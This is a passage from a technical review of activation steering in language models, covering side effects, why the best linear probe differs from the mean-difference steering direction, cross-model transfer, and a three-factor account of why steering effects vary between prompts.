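At the 1-point limit, nearly every edit still changed the behaviour, and most of the failures came from the limit on losses. Not all of these failures indicate real damage, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit, and two of the tests had only 1,500 questions. If an edit changes 3% of the answers, half for the better and half for the worse, the true loss is zero, but the interval still reaches down to about $-1.96\sqrt{0.03/1500}$, or −0.9 points, which is close enough to the limit that a harmless edit could easily fail.

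Tests outside the protected set showed larger losses. At the steering strengths chosen for the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10 points. This figure is rough, because each model answered only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and rose most where the added vector was longest relative to the hidden states. Accuracy may fall more on mathematics than on multiple-choice tests because the model must write out several steps with the edit active throughout, and one wrong step can make the answer wrong. In 12 of 288 comparisons, at least one reply had not ended after 4,096 tokens.

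Tuning the strength only for the target behaviour can do far more harm. Cui and Chen searched strengths of up to 32. The vectors selected for sycophancy lowered MMLU accuracy by 21 points on average, and those for truthfulness lowered it by 13. Limiting the strength to 5 reduced the average loss to 9 points. They recommend a strength of about 1, where scores on most of their behaviour tests peaked.

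Steering can also shift behaviours other than the intended one. Raj added each behaviour's vector at a fixed relative size and measured the other six behaviours. The effect was largest a little before the middle of the network, where the average absolute shift in probability was 0.036. Behaviours whose vectors pointed in similar directions tended to move together, but the correlation was only 0.29, so the angle between two vectors is a poor predictor of how much steering one behaviour will shift the other.

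In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, some weak edits improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains, so they must depend on the vector's direction. This suggests that the vector carries something besides the intended concept.

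## Why the best detector is not the best steering direction

On AxBench, the linear probe detected concepts about as well as the mean difference but steered less than half as well. Both directions come from the same two groups of hidden states. The mean difference follows the line between the two group averages and ignores how much the states vary within each group. A good detector has to account for that variation, so its direction can differ greatly from the mean difference.

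### The best linear detector

A linear detector gives each hidden state the score $w \cdot h$. Write $r$ for the mean difference, as before, and suppose that both groups have the same within-group covariance $\Sigma$. The groups' average scores then differ by $w \cdot r$, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the separation:

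$$d(w) = \frac{w \cdot r}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}.$$

To find the best $w$, substitute $u = \Sigma^{1/2} w$. The separation becomes $u \cdot (\Sigma^{-1/2} r)/\lVert u \rVert$, which is largest when $u$ points along $\Sigma^{-1/2} r$. Therefore

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} r, \qquad d_{\max} = \sqrt{r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r}.$$

Statisticians call this direction the Fisher discriminant. If the groups are Gaussian, no other score separates them with a higher AUROC, and logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, approaches the same direction given enough data.

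For example, let the mean difference be $r = (3, 1)$ and let $\Sigma$ be diagonal with variances 9 and 1. The best detector is $\Sigma^{-1} r = (1/3, 1)$, about 53 degrees away from $r$. It gives the second entry three times the weight of the first, although the groups differ three times as much in the first. The first entry also has three times the standard deviation, so each entry separates the groups by one standard deviation. The detector separates the groups by $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ standard deviations, compared with $10/\sqrt{82} \approx 1.10$ for a score along $r$. For Gaussian groups, these separations correspond to AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.78.

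*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that the two directions coincide when the states vary equally in every direction. Real models differ in how close they come to this. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares mean differences with logistic probes in two models. For compassion, the average cosine between the two was 0.98 or 0.99. For honesty in Qwen, where the groups were harder to separate, it was 0.80.

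### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they used classifiers to interpret brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best detector has the weights $(1, -1)$. Someone who reads these weights as a map of the brain signal would wrongly conclude that the second channel contains it.

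Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the signal's trace in the channels a pattern. Here the pattern is $(1, 0)$. A filter has to amplify the signal and cancel whatever disturbs it, and *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out that the disturbance largely determines the filter's direction. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the groups differ in only one channel, but the best detector gives the other channel twice as much weight.

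Steering requires the pattern, so one would imitate the signal by adding $(1, 0)$ to the recording. Adding the filter instead would put an upside-down heartbeat into the second channel. This mistake wouldn't show in the detector's score, because adding the filter raises the score by 2, while adding the true pattern raises it by only 1.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to recover a pattern from a filter, by multiplying the filter by the covariance of all the data. For two equally large groups, this covariance is $\Sigma + \tfrac14 r r^\top$, and multiplying the Fisher discriminant by it gives

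$$\left(\Sigma + \tfrac14 r r^\top\right)\Sigma^{-1} r = \left(1 + \tfrac14\, r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r\right) r.$$

The best detector's pattern is therefore the mean difference. In the numerical example, the detector $(1/3, 1)$ has the pattern $(4.5, 1.5)$, which is $1.5\,r$.

This does not prove that the mean difference steers better, because the effect of an edit also depends on how later layers use the state. Suppose they respond to a score $\beta \cdot h$. If they use only the first entry of $h$, so that $\beta = (1, 0)$, a step of length 1 along $r$ changes the score by 0.95, and an equal step along the detector changes it by 0.32. But if the model has learned the best detector, so that $\beta = (1/3, 1)$, the changes are 0.63 and 1.05, and the step along the detector has the larger effect. Belrose's argument makes the mean difference the safe choice when $\beta$ is unknown, but not always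 the strongest one, so experiments are needed to find out which direction steers better.

### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, say the idea that probes are best for detection and mean differences are best for steering comes from two 2023 studies of truthfulness. In their own tests on Llama 3.1 8B, this held for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, but the pattern reversed for sycophancy. They attribute the reversal partly to the data.

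Such studies compare a few fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous family between the detector and the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} r.$$

When $\lambda$ is small, the covariance largely determines the direction. As $\lambda$ grows, $w_\lambda$ approaches the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-group variance per entry. In the numerical example $\tau = 5$, and the angle to the mean difference is 19 degrees at $\lambda = \tau$ and less than 3 degrees at $10\tau$. Adding $\lambda I$ also makes the matrix invertible when there are fewer examples than entries. (In that case the family does not reach the Fisher discriminant as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. It ends at the part of $r$ along which the examples showed no within-group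 variation.)

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For detection, they measured each direction's AUROC at the last token of unseen TruthfulQA answers and Yelp reviews. For steering, they added each direction at the last token of a prompt and at every token after it. They measured the effect on truthfulness as the change in the true answer's log-likelihood relative to that of the most likely false answer. For sentiment, the prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and they measured the change in the log-odds of positive words such as "great" against negative ones such as "terrible".

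A comparison at a single strength can favour a direction that just disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how far each edit changed the next-token probabilities after 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences:

$$K = \text{average of } \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{unedited}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{edited}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The researchers steered at six strengths and interpolated to find each direction's effect at the same small value of $K$. They took this value from a moderate edit with the mean difference, separately for each model and concept.

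The table shows each effect relative to that of the mean difference, so 1 means equally strong. For the "best $\lambda$" columns, Sadeghi and Becker chose the strongest direction on one half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half. The last two columns come from a control experiment, described below, in which the detector reads the same kind of text that the experimenter steers.

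| Concept and model | Best $\lambda/\tau$ for detection | Best $\lambda/\tau$ for steering | Effect at $\lambda = \tau$ | Effect at best $\lambda$ | Effect at $\lambda = \tau$, matched texts | Effect at best $\lambda$, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 | 1.01 | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.30 | 1.87 |
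| Sentiment, Llama | 3 | 32 | 0.76 | 1.31 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3 | 32 | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

In all six cases, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detector was. The best detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean differences. Gemma's mean differences scored only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, close to guessing, but steering with them still changed the output. When Sadeghi and Becker varied the allowed side effect from a quarter to four times its original value, the best steering direction stayed at $3\tau$ or beyond in every case.

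They then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, using six directions instead of fourteen. The best directions for steering were nearer the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. Their rule allows the best ranges for detection and steering to overlap, but in 55 of the 59 cases they did not. The 60 results are not independent, because they come from six pairs of model and concept, but they rule out an unlucky choice of layer as the explanation.

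A simple model accounts for most of the pattern. Suppose the output responds only to the part of the edit that lies along the mean difference. The effect of $w_\lambda$, relative to the mean difference, is then

$$\cos(w_\lambda, r) \times \frac{\text{strength at which } w_\lambda \text{ reaches the allowed side effect}}{\text{strength at which } r \text{ reaches it}}.$$

Near the detector end, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, while the side-effect limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The formula predicted where steering would work best in all six cases, and its curves correlated at 0.91 or more with the measured ones. The later layers of these models evidently do not read truthfulness with the best detector's weights, because if they did, the detector would have steered best.

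### The exception for sentiment

For sentiment, the best detectors steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two had 27% to 56% more effect. In Llama and Qwen, the gain was larger than the formula predicted, so part of the edit at right angles to the mean difference must also have affected the output.

Much of this advantage came from the choice of texts. Sadeghi and Becker had computed the directions from the first 120 words of each review, but steered prompts that contained only the first 24 words and the unfinished sentence. In the control experiment, they computed the directions from the steering prompts. The intermediate direction's advantage then disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. At $\lambda = \tau$, directions that had been 76% to 100% as effective as the mean difference were now 22% to 54% as effective. A mean difference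 from full reviews presumably contains features of long texts that do not help in a short prompt. But the control also shortened the texts, so matching them to the prompts may not explain the whole effect.

For truthfulness, matching the texts meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt and changing the separator between question and answer. Unexpectedly, the mean difference in Gemma then lost two thirds of its effect, and even the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ steered 30% better than the mean difference. The best steering direction, at $\lambda = 3\tau$ to $10\tau$, was still closer to the mean difference than the best detector, at $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$.

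Intermediate directions also beat the mean difference for truthfulness at some other layers, by 27% at layer 16 of Llama and by 57% at layer 18. Sadeghi and Becker's result therefore strongly supports moving from the detector toward the mean difference, but gives much weaker support for using the mean difference itself.

### Carrying directions to another model

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether detectors and steering directions from one model work in another. Hidden states in different models have different entries and often different lengths, so they fitted a linear map from model A to model B on 12,800 neutral texts,

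$$h_B \approx M_{A \to B}\, h_A + b,$$

and a separate map in the other direction. A steering vector is a change in the state, so it becomes $M_{A \to B}\, r_A$ in model B, and the constant $b$ cancels. A detector is a set of weights that has to give the same score to a state written in B's entries. Substituting the reverse map into $w_A \cdot h_A$ gives the weights $M_{B \to A}^\top w_A$.

The two rules differ even for a vector with a single entry. If model B stores the same quantity on a scale ten times as large, a steering vector must be ten times as long, while a detector's weight must be a tenth as large.

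Three models and two concepts gave 12 transfers from one model to another. The transferred detectors kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own detector. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own mean difference, and in 11 of the 12 transfers this share was smaller than the detector's.

These shares are hard to compare because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a detector with an AUROC near 1 can lose much of its separation while its AUROC falls only a little. When Sadeghi and Becker compared the separations instead, the detectors kept 65% to 79% and did better than steering in 9 of the 12 transfers. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss in steering. Nine of the transfers were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance. The results suggest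 but don't establish that the models are more alike in the directions that detect a concept than in the directions that steer it.

The tests with the wrong rule gave a clearer result. When Sadeghi and Becker carried detectors into Gemma by the rule for steering vectors, they kept at most 17% of Gemma's own performance above chance. When they carried Gemma's mean differences into the other models by the rule for detectors, the effect was −13% to 7% of those models' own, compared with 62% to 81% under the right rule. Reading and steering directions are evidently different kinds of direction, as the distinction between filters and patterns implies.

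### A perfect probe for tool calls

An experiment with a much larger model found a wide gap between reading and steering. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from running code for mathematics problems they could solve without it. Their prompts made the model put each step under a heading, such as reasoning or code. They averaged the hidden states at the markers that open each kind of heading, then subtracted the code average from the reasoning average. Whenever the model began a new heading, they added this difference at one layer, with a strength of 1.

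An experiment on Llama 3.1 70B compared the mean difference with four other directions of the same length. Two were a trained linear probe and the mean difference with each entry adjusted for its variance. The other two were controls, a random direction and a probe trained on shuffled labels. The table gives the results on 200 new problems.

| Direction | AUROC | Tool calls per problem | Correct answers |
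|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.945 | 0.235 | 69.5% |
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 | 69.5% |
| Variance-adjusted mean difference | 0.961 | 0.405 | 69.0% |
| Random direction | 0.614 | 1.680 | 74.0% |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 | 73.5% |

The probe distinguished the two kinds of heading perfectly, but the model made five times as many tool calls when steered with the probe's direction as when steered with the mean difference. The adjusted mean difference was also a slightly better detector than the plain one, but it suppressed tool calls less.

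In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the model made 3.53 calls per problem without an edit. That experiment is not directly comparable with this one, because the same mean difference left 0.82 calls per problem there and 0.235 here. If the 3.53 baseline applied here, even a random vector at this position would remove about half of the calls. It is safer to compare the other directions with the random vector. The mean difference left 86% fewer calls than the random vector did, and the probe left 26% fewer.

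Accuracy was the same with the mean difference and the probe, so there is no sign that the mean difference did better by disturbing the model more, which could happen even with vectors of equal length. In tests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the vector still removed 70% of tool calls when Chen and colleagues renamed the code heading "Action_B", so the edit does more than block the word "Code".

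### Probe accuracy as evidence of control

A direction that comes from probes can still steer well. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied conflicts between a developer's instruction and a user's, such as when one asks for plain text and the other for a structured format. From the last prompt token of Llama 3.1 8B, the covariance-adjusted direction predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy. A logistic probe reached 92%, and the mean difference reached 81%. (A classifier that knew only the kind of conflict and the style of the prompt scored 80%.)

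Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering on four kinds of conflict and counted only coherent replies. Without steering, 13.2% of these followed the developer. Adding the covariance-adjusted direction, the best detector, raised the share to only 15.6%. Adding the average of four logistic probe directions, each trained on one kind of conflict, raised it to 53.0%. At a lower strength, the average reached 39.5%, while the individual probes reached 11% to 26%. Averaging may have cancelled what was specific to each kind of conflict, as it does in a group mean. They did not steer with the plain mean difference, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have done better still.

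An accurate probe can also fail to give reliable control. *Representation Without Control* (2026) finds a signal in Gemma for whether an earlier gain or loss has been realised or exists only on paper. The signal generalised to new prompts, but steering along its direction did not reliably change how much risk the model took.

A direction's accuracy as a detector is some evidence of how well it controls behavior. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer. Removing directions with detection scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while removing one with a score of 0.778 lowered the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Even the weakest of the three was statistically significant as a detector, so significance alone is weak evidence of control. But each direction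 came from a different model, and three cases are too few to set a threshold.

How well the groups separate along the mean difference may be a better guide to how well steering works. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun found that this separation predicted steering success across 36 sets of prompts. This is only a tendency, though. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, Gemma's mean differences barely separated the groups but still steered the model.

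High probe accuracy is therefore a good reason to test whether a property can be steered, but it does little to justify using the probe's own direction for the test. Computing the mean difference as well takes almost no extra work, because the experimenter already has the labelled hidden states. The experimenter can then steer with each direction and with a random vector, at strengths that produce the same side effect, to compare how well each controls the property, which probe accuracy does not measure.

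## Why the same shift moves some outputs and not others

A mean swap adds the same vector to every input, yet that vector can change the answer to one prompt, leave another unchanged and push a third in the wrong direction. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this by splitting an edit's effect on a single prompt into three factors: how sensitive the output is to the edit, how much more likely the concept can become, and how well the resulting change fits the concept in that prompt.

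### Deriving the three factors

Shafran and Geva measure a concept by the probability that the next token expresses it. For refusal, these tokens would include "cannot" and "won't". Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the token expresses the concept and 0 otherwise. The concept's total probability is $P = \sum_i c_i\,p_i$.

Adding a small vector $v$ to a hidden state changes the logits by about $\Delta z = Jv$, where the matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden state. The probabilities always sum to one, so a token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average:

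$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\,(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z}), \qquad \overline{\Delta z} = \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j.$$

Summing over the concept's tokens gives

$$\Delta P \approx \sum_i p_i\,c_i\,(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z}) = \mathrm{Cov}_p(c, Jv),$$

a covariance over the vocabulary in which each token counts in proportion to its probability. Every covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

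$$\Delta P \approx \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma_p(c)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(c, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

Capacity is high when the edit changes the logits of likely tokens by different amounts. An edit that raised every logit equally would have zero capacity, because the probabilities would stay the same. Responsiveness equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, since $c$ is either 0 or 1. It rises from 0.03 when $P = 0.001$ to 0.4 when $P = 0.2$, peaks at 0.5 when $P = 0.5$, and falls again as the concept becomes certain. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the edit makes the concept less likely.

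For example, suppose only three tokens are possible and the concept is "great". An edit raises the logit of "great" by 1 and that of "fine" by 2, and leaves "bad" unchanged. The table shows the edit's effect on two prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of "great", "fine", "bad" | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 |
| Capacity | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Responsiveness | 0.40 | 0.40 |
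| Alignment | −0.11 | 0.45 |
| Product, the first-order change in $P$ | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| Exact probability of "great" after the edit | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The edit changes the logits identically in both prompts, and "great" starts at the same probability. In the first prompt, however, most of the remaining probability is on "fine", whose logit rises more than that of "great", so the probability of "great" falls. In a real model, $J$ also differs between prompts, so the logits would change by different amounts.

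Some of the variation comes from measuring the effect as a change in probability. The same covariance can be written as

$$\Delta P \approx P(1-P)\,\big(\overline{\Delta z}_{\text{concept}} - \overline{\Delta z}_{\text{other}}\big),$$

where each average covers one set of tokens, weighted by probability. The bracket is the change in the concept's log-odds. An edit that raises only the concept's logits, by 1 each, always raises the log-odds by 1. But to first order it adds 0.16 to the probability when $P = 0.2$ and only 0.001 when $P = 0.001$. (The ratio of 160 is larger than the ratio of the two responsiveness values because capacity also falls when the affected tokens are rare.) Such an edit would look erratic to someone who counts words in the output and perfectly regular to someone who measures log-odds.

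### Testing the factors

Shafran and Geva tested the decomposition on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each of 50 concepts, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a set of texts that expressed the concept and a set of neutral texts. Shafran and Geva defined the concept by the tokens that occurred only in the first set, and used both sets to compute the mean difference and train a linear probe.

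For capacity, they tested a prediction of how much the output would change. If $v$ has length 1 and the edit adds $\alpha v$, the KL divergence between the edited and unedited probabilities should be about $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\sigma_p(Jv)^2$, and the measured values were close to this. Sadeghi and Becker measure side effect as the average of the same divergence over neutral text, so holding it constant gave all their directions the same total effect on that text.

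By a standard measure of concentration, the outputs were sensitive to a median of between 23 and 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions of the hidden state, and these directions changed with the context. Mean differences had 90% more capacity than random vectors of the same length and 26% more than linear probes. Even so, only a small part of a mean difference may lie in the sensitive directions. If 1% of the directions carried all the sensitivity equally, a random vector would have 1% of its squared length in them, and a vector with 1.9 times the capacity would have about 4%.

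To test responsiveness, Shafran and Geva measured which tokens gained probability when they steered with finite edits. While the text stayed fairly fluent, 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Steering with random vectors produced the same pattern, so the limit on which tokens gain probability comes mainly from the context. This limit is loose, because Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and the top 2.5% includes about 3,200.

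For alignment, they computed the direction that would raise a concept's probability most efficiently in each of several neutral contexts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers, their cosine was still below 0.2 in most of the models. A direction taken from one context and used in another kept less than 10% of the local direction's alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones. This helps explain why a fixed vector can work but still be unreliable. Many directions with a pairwise cosine of 0.2 each have a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ with their average, so one vector can partly fit all of them without fitting any well.

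The factors also vary between tokens in a single prompt. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva added the mean difference for "green" at different tokens. The output was most sensitive at the final token, but the alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". By the first-order formula, editing at the word "green" had 3.2 times as much effect on the probability of answering "green" as editing at the final token.

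Their largest experiment used 16,000 passages of web text. They added each concept's mean difference at one of the last eight tokens, measured the change in the concept's probability at the final token, and compared cases in the top quarter of each factor with cases in the bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse it, making the concept less likely. When all three were low, the shift had practically no effect.

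For a very small edit, these losses follow from the formula, since a product is small when one of its factors is small. The experiment shows that edits of ordinary size still behave this way, and that all three factors vary widely enough in ordinary text to matter. The 95% loss also depends on measuring the absolute change in probability. If the concept's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, it has increased tenfold, but the measured change is only 0.0009.

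### Causal probes

The last section found that a good detector often steers badly. Shafran and Geva traced part of the problem to capacity and tried to repair it. For each concept, they averaged the matrix

$$G = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

over many texts and positions. For any vector $v$, $v^\top G v$ is the square of its capacity, so the leading eigenvectors of the average are the directions to which the output is most sensitive. They then trained a linear probe as usual, but after every training step projected it onto up to 128 of these directions. They call the result a causal probe.

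Researchers steered 16 neutral openings with each method and scored the continuations for concept and fluency. The median improvement over an ordinary probe was 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, so ordinary probes evidently rely partly on directions that help detection but have little effect on the output.

Causal probes often steered only about as well as the mean difference, which takes much less compute because it needs no derivatives. They are therefore more useful as evidence about why probes fail than as a replacement for the mean swap. The decomposition can also help in choosing where to edit. Shafran and Geva found that, in longer generations, steering was especially effective at positions where the product of the three factors was high.

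### Inputs that move the wrong way

Researchers noticed that steering effects varied between inputs before anyone decomposed the variation. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* credits a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues with showing that contrastive activation addition could work on average while having no effect, or the opposite effect, on many individual inputs. An average can hide this variation. If an edit raises the log-odds of the target answer by 1 on 70% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is still +0.4.

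The same study found that some behaviours didn't respond at any layer or strength, and that changing the prompt could weaken a vector that had worked before. Bas and Novak (2025) report two more of that study's findings in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. Some behaviours were "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector reliably had the opposite effect, and spurious biases accounted for a substantial part of the effect on individual inputs. For instance, a vector that partly encodes an answer letter would help when that letter marks the target answer and hurt when it doesn't.

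### Uncertain and confident errors

Sadeghi and Becker found a clear difference between inputs when they tried to make models answer "I don't know". They gave their three models 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and allowed that answer. For each question, they generated one answer from each model by always choosing the most likely token, and five more by random sampling. When all six answers failed, they called the error confident if at least four of the five samples repeated the first answer, and uncertain if at most two did.

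The steering vector was the mean hidden state for questions where none of the six answers was correct, minus the mean for questions where at least one was. The models had declined to answer most of the questions in the first group, so the vector mainly separates questions a model declines from questions it gets right. The table shows the percentage-point increase in "I don't know" answers under steering. The random vector had the same side effect on neutral text.

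| Questions | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, random vector | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |

When a model's samples disagree, no answer has a large lead, so a modest shift can make "I don't know" the most likely reply. When the model is confidently wrong, its answer has a lead that the same shift rarely overcomes. Stronger random vectors also changed uncertain errors far more often than confident ones, which fits this explanation. The mean difference added many more abstentions than random vectors did at the same level of side effects, so the direction of the shift also matters.

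Steering could not supply missing facts. On questions where the first answer was wrong but at least one sample was right, it corrected 11% of answers in Llama and 3% in the other two models, while random vectors corrected 6% to 9%. These groups contained only 33 to 71 questions, so the differences mean little. The results are mixed for reducing false statements, because steering removes many of the errors that repeated sampling would have exposed anyway but few of those that a model repeats consistently.

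Using a probe to choose which questions to steer can reduce the loss of correct answers. Sadeghi and Becker steered only the questions that the probe flagged as having no reachable answer. In Qwen, the loss of correct answers fell from 3 points to 0.8, and 84% of the gain on uncertain errors remained. In Llama, the loss fell from 7 points to 2, and 65% of the gain remained. Gemma lost almost no correct answers even without the probe. Selecting questions by the model's uncertainty about its first answer token, which requires no probe, worked better than the probe in Llama and worse in Qwen.

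### Predicting which behaviours respond

Braun used his 36 sets of paired prompts to look for predictors, in the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat, of whether a behaviour will respond to steering before any steering tests are run. One predictor was the separation of the two groups along the mean difference, discussed in the last section. The other was how well the pairs agree, measured by the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference. The more similar the pairs' differences were, the more reliably the vector worked.

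If the pairs scatter around the mean difference $r$ with total variance $V$, a typical cosine is about

$$\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2 + V}}.$$

The same ratio of $V$ to $\lVert r\rVert^2$ determines how many pairs an accurate mean requires, which is why Braun's vectors converged faster for behaviours that were easier to steer. Agreement may be low because the model represents the behaviour differently in different prompts, so no single vector fits them all. Or the pairs may differ in irrelevant ways that average out, in which case steering could still succeed. Braun favours the first explanation and concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly.

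His comparison of seven kinds of prompt is consistent with that. Behaviours that responded well to one kind of vector tended to respond well to the others, so the wording of the prompts is unlikely to explain most of the differences between behaviours.

Bas and Novak appear to contradict Braun about separation. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, professions, punctuation habits and famous scientists. The correlation between each vector's separation and its steering success was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong relation but not a weak one.

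The two studies measured different things, however. Braun divided the distance between the groups by their spread along the line between their means. Bas and Novak used an unscaled difference, which their paper describes once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores. If it was a distance between activations, groups 6 apart with a spread of 6 would count as twice as separated as groups 3 apart with a spread of 1, although the second pair overlaps far less. Sampling noise also inflates raw distances. In Bas and Novak's data, the distance shrank as they added examples, while steering improved.

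The two studies also defined success differently. Braun measured how reliably the vector moved the model's choice between two answers. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 score how strongly the steered replies expressed the trait, without subtracting the unsteered model's score. A trait that Llama already shows would therefore score well even if the vector did nothing. Bas and Novak's result is a good reason not to choose vectors by raw distance, but it doesn't test Braun's predictor.

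The kind of behaviour was more informative. Bas and Novak compared steering with instructing the same model to play the part. The table gives average trait scores out of 100.

| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

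As in Cui and Chen's tests, steering worked better on general tendencies than on targets that need specific knowledge. The three factors suggest this is because a cheerful word is a plausible next token in almost any reply, whereas "radium" has almost no probability until the text is already about chemistry. The high scores may overstate how well steering worked, because it also reduced coherence to 49 out of 100, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance to 44. One of the largest gains over prompting was in hallucination, and judges can mistake damaged text for hallucination.

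### A medical test with no net gain

Steering can also change many answers without improving them. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct the mistakes of Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions. The model answered each question ten times with written reasoning. If at least six answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking", since the model could usually answer the question but had reasoned its way to a wrong answer.

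A probe on the last token of the finished answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. That is a weak signal, because always guessing the more common class would score 66.7%. A probe distinguishing overthinking from correct answers was more accurate, at 81.5%.

Liu then steered toward the correct answers in 29 configurations, including mean differences, probe directions, edits at several layers and vectors from the end of the prompt. None reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. The main version changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. In terms of the decomposition, the edits had enough capacity, since 38% to 56% of answers changed in the three conditions Liu examined in detail, but they did not favour the right answer.

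Liu attributes the failures to overlap between the vector and directions the model needs for the task. About 88% of each contrast between correct answers and one kind of error lay along a shared direction that separates correct from incorrect answers in general. For refusal, which Liu could steer, almost none of the vector was shared in this way. Some overlap is inevitable because every contrast uses the same mean over correct answers. But the difference between overthinking and errors from missing knowledge, which doesn't involve correct answers, still had a cosine of 0.86 with the shared direction.

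Two interventions support this explanation. Adding the shared direction, which should have pushed states toward those of correct answers, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.6 points, while removing random directions did not lower it on average. Liu acknowledges that the results would fit equally well if the overthinking direction were a necessary part of correct reasoning. The comparison with refusal involves only two behaviours, so it can't establish how much overlap is too much.

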